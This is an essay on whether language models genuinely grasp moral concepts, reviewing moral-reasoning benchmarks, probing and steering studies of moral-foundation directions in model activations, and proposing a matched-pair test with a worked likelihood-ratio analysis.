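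*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from six models with answers from ordinary people. Nearly 600 raters in each of two experiments compared pairs of answers on how well they identified the morally important features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and noticed missing information. The first experiment used 12 published scenarios, and no model's answers were significantly worse than the human answers on any of these tasks. The second used 12 new scenarios that avoided morally loaded language and buried the important features among irrelevant details. In this experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than people at identifying those features.

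The differences were modest. The researchers gave each model a score β, with ordinary people at 0. The probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to the human one is then:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude scored −0.35 on identifying features in the second experiment, which means raters would prefer its answer about 41 per cent of the time. The other three models did not differ significantly from people. Kilov and colleagues had chosen the best human answer for each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than an average person would give. Professional philosophers did no better than the other human participants, which suggests either that expertise adds little here or that the raters didn't reward it.

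Someone can miss a morally relevant detail and still have the concepts needed to judge it. A guest may not notice that a joke has humiliated the host's son, then condemn the joke as soon as somebody points out his expression. She already understood humiliation and wrongness but wasn't paying attention. Kilov and colleagues found that models did about as well as people at giving reasons for the features they had identified, so some of the models may be more like this guest than like someone who doesn't see what is wrong with humiliation.

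A larger test, *MoReBench* (2025), led to a dispute about how well models recognise moral considerations. Chiu, Lee and colleagues recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write 23,018 criteria for judging how well someone reasons about 1,000 scenarios, such as whether to force down an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked with care. Another language model checked whether the tested models' reasoning met each criterion. On average, the models met about 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful recommendations, but only 47.9 per cent of those for integrating conflicting considerations, according to the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives the lower figure as 41.5 per cent.

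Zhu and Lazar object that a model may be able to recognise a consideration that its answer leaves out. They asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 scenarios, the criteria from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had listed, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72 per cent. Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the human criteria were too specific. When they had models rewrite 44 per cent of these criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

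The first of these results is more convincing than the second. Making a criterion more general also tends to make it easier to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, barely below the best model's 91.8. This could mean that small models reason about morality almost as well as large ones, or that the new criteria no longer distinguish good reasoning from mediocre reasoning.

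Even so, the original scores don't show that models reason badly. For *MoReBench*, experts tried to write high-quality analyses of 30 scenarios, but their analyses scored only about 0.53 to 0.55 under the same formula, where a perfect score is 1. Evidently, one good moral thinker doesn't mention everything that another would.

The most important result for the fixed points is that models can list considerations the philosophers left out. Zhu and Lazar compared the two sets of criteria in the 100 scenarios where the philosophers seemed to have the most to add. Across 11 models, 47 of the criteria that only the models listed concerned humiliation or shame, compared with four of those that only the philosophers listed. These numbers are rough because another model did the labelling. The models mention humiliation without being asked about it. But mentioning that an act would humiliate someone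 isn't quite the same as judging that this counts against it, and Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

### Ranking wrongs and recognising them

Suppose a woman has promised to drive a friend to the hospital and to attend her daughter's recital, and she can't do both. She keeps changing her mind about which promise it would be worse to break. She finds the choice difficult because she thinks breaking either promise is pro tanto wrong, so nobody would conclude from her wavering that she doesn't understand why it is wrong to break promises.

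The moral fixed points are pro tanto claims too, so they don't settle how humiliation compares with disloyalty or a broken promise. A model could rank these differently every time someone asked and still accept every fixed point. It could even rank them in a cycle and still judge each one wrong. Wasson and colleagues asked only which of two situations was morally *worse*, so a model could answer all their questions without saying whether either situation was wrong.

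A thinker who can't rank two wrongs even when one is obviously worse seems not to understand wrongness. Someone who wasn't sure whether torturing a stranger was worse than interrupting him, for example, would have a serious problem with the concept. But Wasson and colleagues grouped violations of roughly similar severity, which makes the comparisons harder and unstable rankings more forgivable.

However, the defence applies only when moral considerations conflict. To regard something as a moral consideration, a thinker has to give it some weight, and it should settle the matter when nothing weighs against it. The fixed points describe cases of this kind: humiliating people *simply* for pleasure, torturing them *merely* because of an inconvenience, and breaking a promise *merely* for convenience. The words "simply" and "merely" exclude the competing reasons that make a dilemma hard. If a model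 changed its verdict on one of these cases because of a new label or a sad preamble, a conflict between values could not explain the change.

None of these results shows how consistently models affirm the fixed points. Wasson and colleagues asked about comparisons, *MoReBench* consists of dilemmas, and Libert and colleagues' clear cases concern following agreed instructions or obeying the law. The shift that Shaw and colleagues found in low-ambiguity scenarios is the most worrying evidence, while the insider-trading refusals are somewhat reassuring.

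A direct test would present each fixed point as a series of concrete cases, varying the wording, the order of the options and the emotional tone. The question would be whether there is *any* moral reason against the act, so that a model could answer yes even if it rated the act as justified overall. The test would also need cases that sound similar but involve no wrong, such as a comedian who hires a friend to humiliate him on stage. Otherwise a model could pass by condemning every case containing the word "humiliate".

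If a model passed a consistency test, we could conclude that its use of "wrong" isn't arbitrary. But it might be consistent because it reproduces patterns in moral text, rather than because it grasps wrongness.

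## Do a model's moral verdicts come from a concept or from learned answers?

Suppose one model has memorised what people say about humiliation, and another understands why it is wrong to humiliate people for fun. Both will condemn it, and both may keep condemning it however someone words the question, so a consistency test can't distinguish them. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). The output of a model that only reproduces patterns from moral text can look exactly like the result of moral reasoning.

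Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate. It is competent if it also produces them *because of* morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the roadmap, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Some researchers have concluded from such findings that models have moral expertise, but May thinks this "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for". He doesn't believe current models are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

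Competence in this sense isn't quite the same as having the concept "wrong". A dog that plays more gently when another dog yelps is responding to a morally relevant consideration, but few people would say the dog judges rough play to be wrong. Still, if a model's verdicts didn't depend on morally relevant considerations at all, they could hardly come from a grasp of wrongness.

### What existing tests measure

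Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, for example from crowd workers or experts. Sixty-six of the papers used a fixed set of cases. Many of these cases are public, so a newer model may have been trained on them and could score well by reproducing memorized answers.

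About half of the papers, 33, also asked for justifications. These are limited evidence of a concept, because people publish their reasons along with their verdicts. A popular source of test cases is a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. A model trained on such discussions could reproduce the arguments as easily as the votes. *MoReBench*, which grades a model's reasoning, has the same limitation. Scale Labs introduced it as a way to tell coherent moral reasoning from "surface-level compliance", but a model can also learn from text what good moral reasoning looks like.

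Fewer papers examined what the verdicts depend on. Twenty-three assessed whether models weigh the morally relevant features of a case, some only indirectly. Only one gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find the relevant details.

According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, benchmarks define moral competence in different ways and so support different conclusions about what models can do. They usually adapt psychological tests designed for people. These tests assume that whoever takes them understands the moral concepts involved, which is in doubt for models. For example, asking a woman how much loyalty matters to her can measure her values because we already assume that she knows what loyalty is.

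Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on questions they can't have seen before and would get wrong by guessing what people want to hear. They would also ask each question in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when researchers asked for a short free response instead of a multiple-choice answer. Most importantly, they would vary both the relevant and the irrelevant details of each case. Lying to one's husband is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A model that changes its verdict for the party but not for the day of the week is doing what a competent judge would do.

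### Why the fixed points are the hardest case

A teacher who suspects that a child has only memorised her times tables can ask for 17 × 23, which tests the same skill but has an answer the child is unlikely to have memorised. We can't test a model on the moral fixed points this way. Whether it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure is a single question with a very familiar answer, so we can only ask about new cases or about what follows from the claim.

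The model's "yes" could also come from pretraining, post-training or a grasp of "wrong", and any one of these could be enough to produce it. So a model could have the concept and still answer from memory, as adults who understand multiplication do when asked for 7 × 8. We therefore need questions on which memory and understanding are likely to give different answers.

Developers could instead try to remove one of the causes by training a model on text that never describes humiliation. They could then describe a case of it to the model and see whether the model condemns it based on what it has learned about other wrongs. Researchers already restrict training data in this way to study grammar. Removing humiliation would be much harder, because so many novels, court reports and memories of school describe it, often without using the word.

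### People are taught too

We shouldn't conclude that a model can't grasp the claim about humiliation just because it learned the claim from people, since children learn it that way too. A father tells off his son for imitating a classmate's stammer, and the boy accepts that it was wrong before he could have worked this out himself. When he grows up, nobody thinks he lacks the concept because his father taught him.

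He shows that he understands the lesson by what he can do with it. His father may have told him, in the same tone, to keep his elbows off the table. The son later decides that elbows don't matter much, but he still thinks it was wrong to imitate the stammer, because it hurt the classmate. When he sees his father make fun of a nervous waiter, he realises that this is wrong for the same reason, so he can now use the lesson to criticise the person who taught it to him.

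A model could show similar signs of understanding. Post-training might discourage it from both bullying and swearing. If it has a good grasp of "wrong", it should be able to explain why bullying is usually a moral matter and swearing often isn't. It should also be able to find fault with something its raters approved of.

A correct verdict about the waiter is stronger evidence that the boy has the concept of humiliation than that the model does. The boy has heard only a few remarks about humiliation, so he is very likely extending what he learned when he judges the case correctly. A model is trained on far more text about humiliation than anyone could read in a lifetime, and that text may include a case almost exactly like the waiter's.

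### Reading a model's internal activity

Since a model's answers can have several causes, researchers also look at what happens inside it. As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector for every token. The vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that calculates a score from these numbers:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

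Here the h's are the activations. Researchers choose the w's and b so that, on labelled examples, the score is positive for one kind of text and negative for another. The w's define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score shows how far along that direction a text's activations lie. If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information about the difference between the two kinds.

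In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on two small open base models and checked some of the results on a larger one. He used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each of the six categories of moral concern in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty). Each pair matched a sentence about a moral matter with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. In both small models, the probes for all six categories reached 100 per cent accuracy at some layer. But he tested them on few sentences, and even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent.

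He then compared the directions the probes had found, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The six directions would nearly coincide if the model represented only that a sentence was about morality, and they would be at right angles if it represented the six concerns as unrelated. Their average similarity was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so the model seems to represent the concerns as different but related.

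Reblitz-Richardson tested whether probes for any six subjects would overlap this much by training probes in the same way for six nonmoral distinctions, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment. Their average similarity was only 0.013. This is a good control, but the moral directions may still overlap because they all register emotion, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty are also more emotional than their neutral partners. He acknowledges this possibility but did not run the further test that could rule it out.

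### What appears before post-training

Reblitz-Richardson also tested 37 saved versions of one model from the early part of its pretraining. Before training began, the probes were right 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Their accuracy rose to 73 per cent after 1,000 training steps and 97 per cent after 5,000. By then the average similarity between the directions had risen from 0.06 to 0.34, and it later fell slightly to 0.29. No human had rated the model's outputs at this stage, so predicting text was enough to produce these distinctions.

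Some of them may be fairly shallow. In the fully trained version of this model, the probes were already at least 94 per cent accurate at the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words of a sentence. This suggests that the probes can get much of the answer from word choice. A sentence containing "betrayed" resembles other sentences about disloyalty, and a model can learn that resemblance through distributional competence, without knowing what follows from a betrayal.

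*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers more models, comparing seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The researchers collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations. Some of the care scenarios come close to the fixed point about humiliation. In one, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play, and in another, a man snickers at a cancer patient's bald head.

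The comparison scenarios described breaches of social convention, which are a more demanding contrast than neutral sentences. For each foundation, the researchers averaged the activations for its scenarios and subtracted the average for the conventional breaches. They tested the resulting direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the comparison posts with statistical significance.

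But the separation was not large. One of the paper's measures is the probability that a randomly chosen post about a foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, where 50 per cent would mean no separation. The median across the base models was about 61 per cent for authority, the easiest foundation to separate, and 56 per cent for loyalty, the hardest. The researchers took these figures from layers they had selected because separation was strongest there. The base models evidently carry some information about these moral categories, but the directions sort ordinary posts only a little better than chance.

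The effect of post-training on the distinctions varied by model. It made care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and all five foundations harder to separate in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the directions more stable in both Llama models. Before post-training, the direction pointed the wrong way in a quarter to a third of the layers, with moral posts scoring lower than the comparison posts, but afterwards it did so in only 3 or 4 per cent.

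These results count against one version of the view that models have only learned answers. In that version, raters teach models to condemn certain things, and nothing inside a base model corresponds to the difference between moral and other matters. The results don't show that a base model judges anything to be wrong. The researchers found distinctions between subjects, and a model can distinguish texts about care from other texts without having a view about whether anyone should be cared for.

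### Why a direction isn't yet a concept

A probe shows that researchers can extract information from a model's activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information for anything. Similarly, a scientist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, though the tree doesn't use the rings to keep track of the weather.

The information may not be about wrongness, even if the model uses it. Praise for a nurse's kindness and complaints about a bully both concern care, so a direction for care could rank them equally high. *Tracing Moral Foundations* also breaks some models' activations down into narrower features and examines which texts activate the features closest to each moral direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one care feature responds to text condemning bullying and coercion, which is promising, but another responds to descriptions of low-calorie, nutritious food. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,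 one of the authority features responds to mentions of assistants and their job titles. The moral directions seem to mix moral concerns with subjects that often come up alongside them.

A concept should also be able to combine with others in new thoughts. Reblitz-Richardson tested something like this with 300 dilemmas in which two concerns conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more of agony. If the model understood this as a conflict between care and authority, one might expect its representation of the dilemma to draw on the directions for both. The model's representations of the dilemmas did draw on both relevant directions, but only slightly. On average, the two accounted for about 12 per cent of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4 per cent for directions for other concerns. Reblitz-Richardson thinks part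 of the rest represents the conflict itself, though he also found that some of it reflects the different style in which the dilemmas were written.

### What an intervention adds

To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers can change the model's activations while it is working and see what happens to its output. One method, called steering, adds some amount of a direction to the activations:

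h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original vector of activations, v is the direction, and α determines how strongly the activations are pushed along it, with a negative α pushing them the opposite way. If adding the care direction changes the model's answer, the direction can affect what the model does and isn't only a record that an observer can read, like the rings of a tree.

*Tracing Moral Foundations* steered all 14 models while they answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's score for that foundation rose steadily with steering in one direction and fell with steering in the other. Of the 11 models also given a test of general knowledge, none lost more than 2.25 percentage points at the steering strengths used in the main experiment, so steering wasn't simply breaking the models.

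The effects varied a lot in size. The strongest push in the main experiment was a fifth the size of a typical activation vector. At the reported rates, it would move the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.28 of a point on the questionnaire's five-point scale, and its base version by about 0.08. Post-training had the opposite effect on the Qwen models, making them two to four times harder to steer.

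This is better evidence than a probe alone could provide, because it shows that the direction can affect the model's answers about its values. But something can affect moral answers without being a moral concept. Two glasses of wine may lead a man to say that generosity matters more to him, though wine contains no concept of generosity. Similarly, pushing a model towards care might make its answers gentler without affecting how it decides whether an act is wrong. The questionnaire can't rule this out, because it measures how much the model says it values care, not whether it can recognise a failure of care in a new case.

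Reblitz-Richardson's own interventions are more preliminary. Removing a direction changed how the larger model continued texts about the corresponding concern, and adding it had a graded effect. He did not compare these effects with those of adding or removing an unrelated direction, so he says the results don't show that the effects are specific to the moral directions.

If a moral concept consists of relations among internal states, as conceptual-role theorists think, a convincing intervention would have several connected effects. Suppose researchers found a state that was active when the model read about someone humiliating a colleague for fun. Suppressing that state should make the model less likely to call the act wrong, to say that the colleague deserves an apology, and to refuse to help plan a repeat. The model should still be able to report that the colleague turned red and left early.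 If suppressing the state changed only the word "wrong", the state would look more like part of a learned reply.

### A test for one fixed point

The evidence so far concerns broad categories such as care. A test of the claim that it is pro tanto wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure would have to be more specific. It could begin with a description like this: At an office party, Priya asks Owen, who stammers, to read out a long toast. She has told the other guests to count how often he gets stuck. Owen turns red and his voice shakes. Priya films him and watches the video again at home because it makes her laugh.

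The description leaves out words such as "humiliate", "mock" and "cruel", which would already imply part of the verdict. Kilov and colleagues criticise existing tests for relying too heavily on scenarios that already highlight the morally relevant features. The model then has to say whether there is *any* moral reason against what Priya did. Researchers should ask this in several formats, since Oh and Demberg found that even relabelling the options can change a model's answer.

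The second version keeps the toast, the stammer, the counting, the video and the laughter, but removes what made the act wrong. Here, Owen is a comedian who has asked Priya for a comic roast. He chose the toast because he knew he would get stuck on it, and he can stop whenever he likes. A model that reacts to a stammer together with laughter will condemn both versions, so a model should get credit only if it judges both correctly.

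A model might pass by learning that anything is fine if the target agrees to it. So in a third version, Owen agrees to the roast only because Priya is his manager and has hinted that his contract depends on it. His agreement is still in the text, but the moral reason against the roast applies again. A fourth version changes only the day of the party, to a Tuesday, which should not affect the verdict.

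Adding a version in which the whole town approves of what Priya did to Owen would help catch a model that uses "wrong" only for what people condemn.

Other questions would put the moral claim inside a conditional, where nobody is asserting it. Suppose Omar accepts that if it is wrong to humiliate people for fun, then it is wrong to sell tickets to watch. He also insists that selling the tickets isn't wrong. What does this commit him to saying about humiliating people for fun? He is committed to saying that it isn't wrong. A model that replies that humiliation is always wrong has repeated its usual verdict without answering the question.

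Success on this question alone would show only that the model can treat the claim as a step in an argument, because it could answer just as well if an invented word such as "blorp" replaced "wrong". The test also needs conditional questions that depend on what the words mean, such as whether it would still have been wrong to film Owen if he had asked for the video so he could show it to his speech therapist.

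Finally, researchers should give the test to the same model before and after post-training. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, but researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to different continuations, for example that Priya owed Owen an apology or that Owen thanked her for a great evening. If the base model already distinguishes the cruel toast from the agreed roast, raters can't have taught it the difference. If only the post-trained model does, post-training may have taught it the verdicts, or it may have taught it to answer questions using distinctions it could already draw.

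Post-training could even make a model do worse on the test. If raters disliked all jokes about people's disabilities, the post-trained model might classify both the agreed roast and the cruel toast as wrong, although the base model had distinguished them. Its verdicts against humiliation would then be firmer but depend less on what makes humiliation wrong.

### How much would passing the test show?

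We can estimate how strongly a result supports the view that a model's answers come from the concept by comparing how likely the result is on each hypothesis:

P(result | concept) ÷ P(result | learned answers)

Suppose a model simply says yes when asked whether it is wrong to humiliate people for fun. Nobody has measured the relevant probabilities, but suppose this answer has a probability of 0.98 if it comes from the concept and 0.97 if the model has only learned answers. The ratio is about 1.01, so someone who had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the model was using the concept should still think the chance is about 10 per cent.

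Now suppose the model judges ten matched pairs, each with a case of humiliation and a version with the wrong removed. If the model has the concept, it has a 0.9 chance of getting each pair right, and if it has only learned answers, it has a 0.6 chance. If the pairs are independent and it gets all ten right, the ratio is (0.9 ÷ 0.6)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The person who began at 10 per cent should now be at about 87 per cent.

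Mistakes reduce the ratio quickly, because on these figures a mistake is four times as likely from a model that has only learned answers.

| Result | Support for the concept over learned answers |
|---|---|
| A plain "yes" | 1.01 to 1 |
| 10 of 10 pairs correct | 58 to 1 |
| 9 of 10 pairs correct | 9.6 to 1 |
| 8 of 10 pairs correct | 1.6 to 1 |

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If the innocent version in every pair says that the target agreed, a model that has learned to look for agreement may get all ten right for the same reason. Ten correct answers would then be little more evidence than one, which favors a concept over learned answers by only 1.5 to 1. Researchers could reduce this problem by varying what makes the innocent version innocent. In one pair the target might be an actor playing a part, and in another the person laughing might not know that anyone had been hurt.

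The figure of 0.6 may also be too low. People have written a lot about comic roasts, and about bullies who claim to be joking, so learned answers might cover most of the pairs. If they gave a model a 0.85 chance of getting each pair right, ten correct answers would favour the concept by less than 2 to 1. That chance would rise further once the test was public, because later models could learn the answers from it.

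A model might also have learned to predict what people will condemn, which is more general than learning a stock of answers. Such a model could do as well on the matched pairs as one that had the concept, however many pairs there were. The version in which the whole town approves would be more informative but not decisive, because a model that predicts opinion well may also predict that most readers would disagree with the town.
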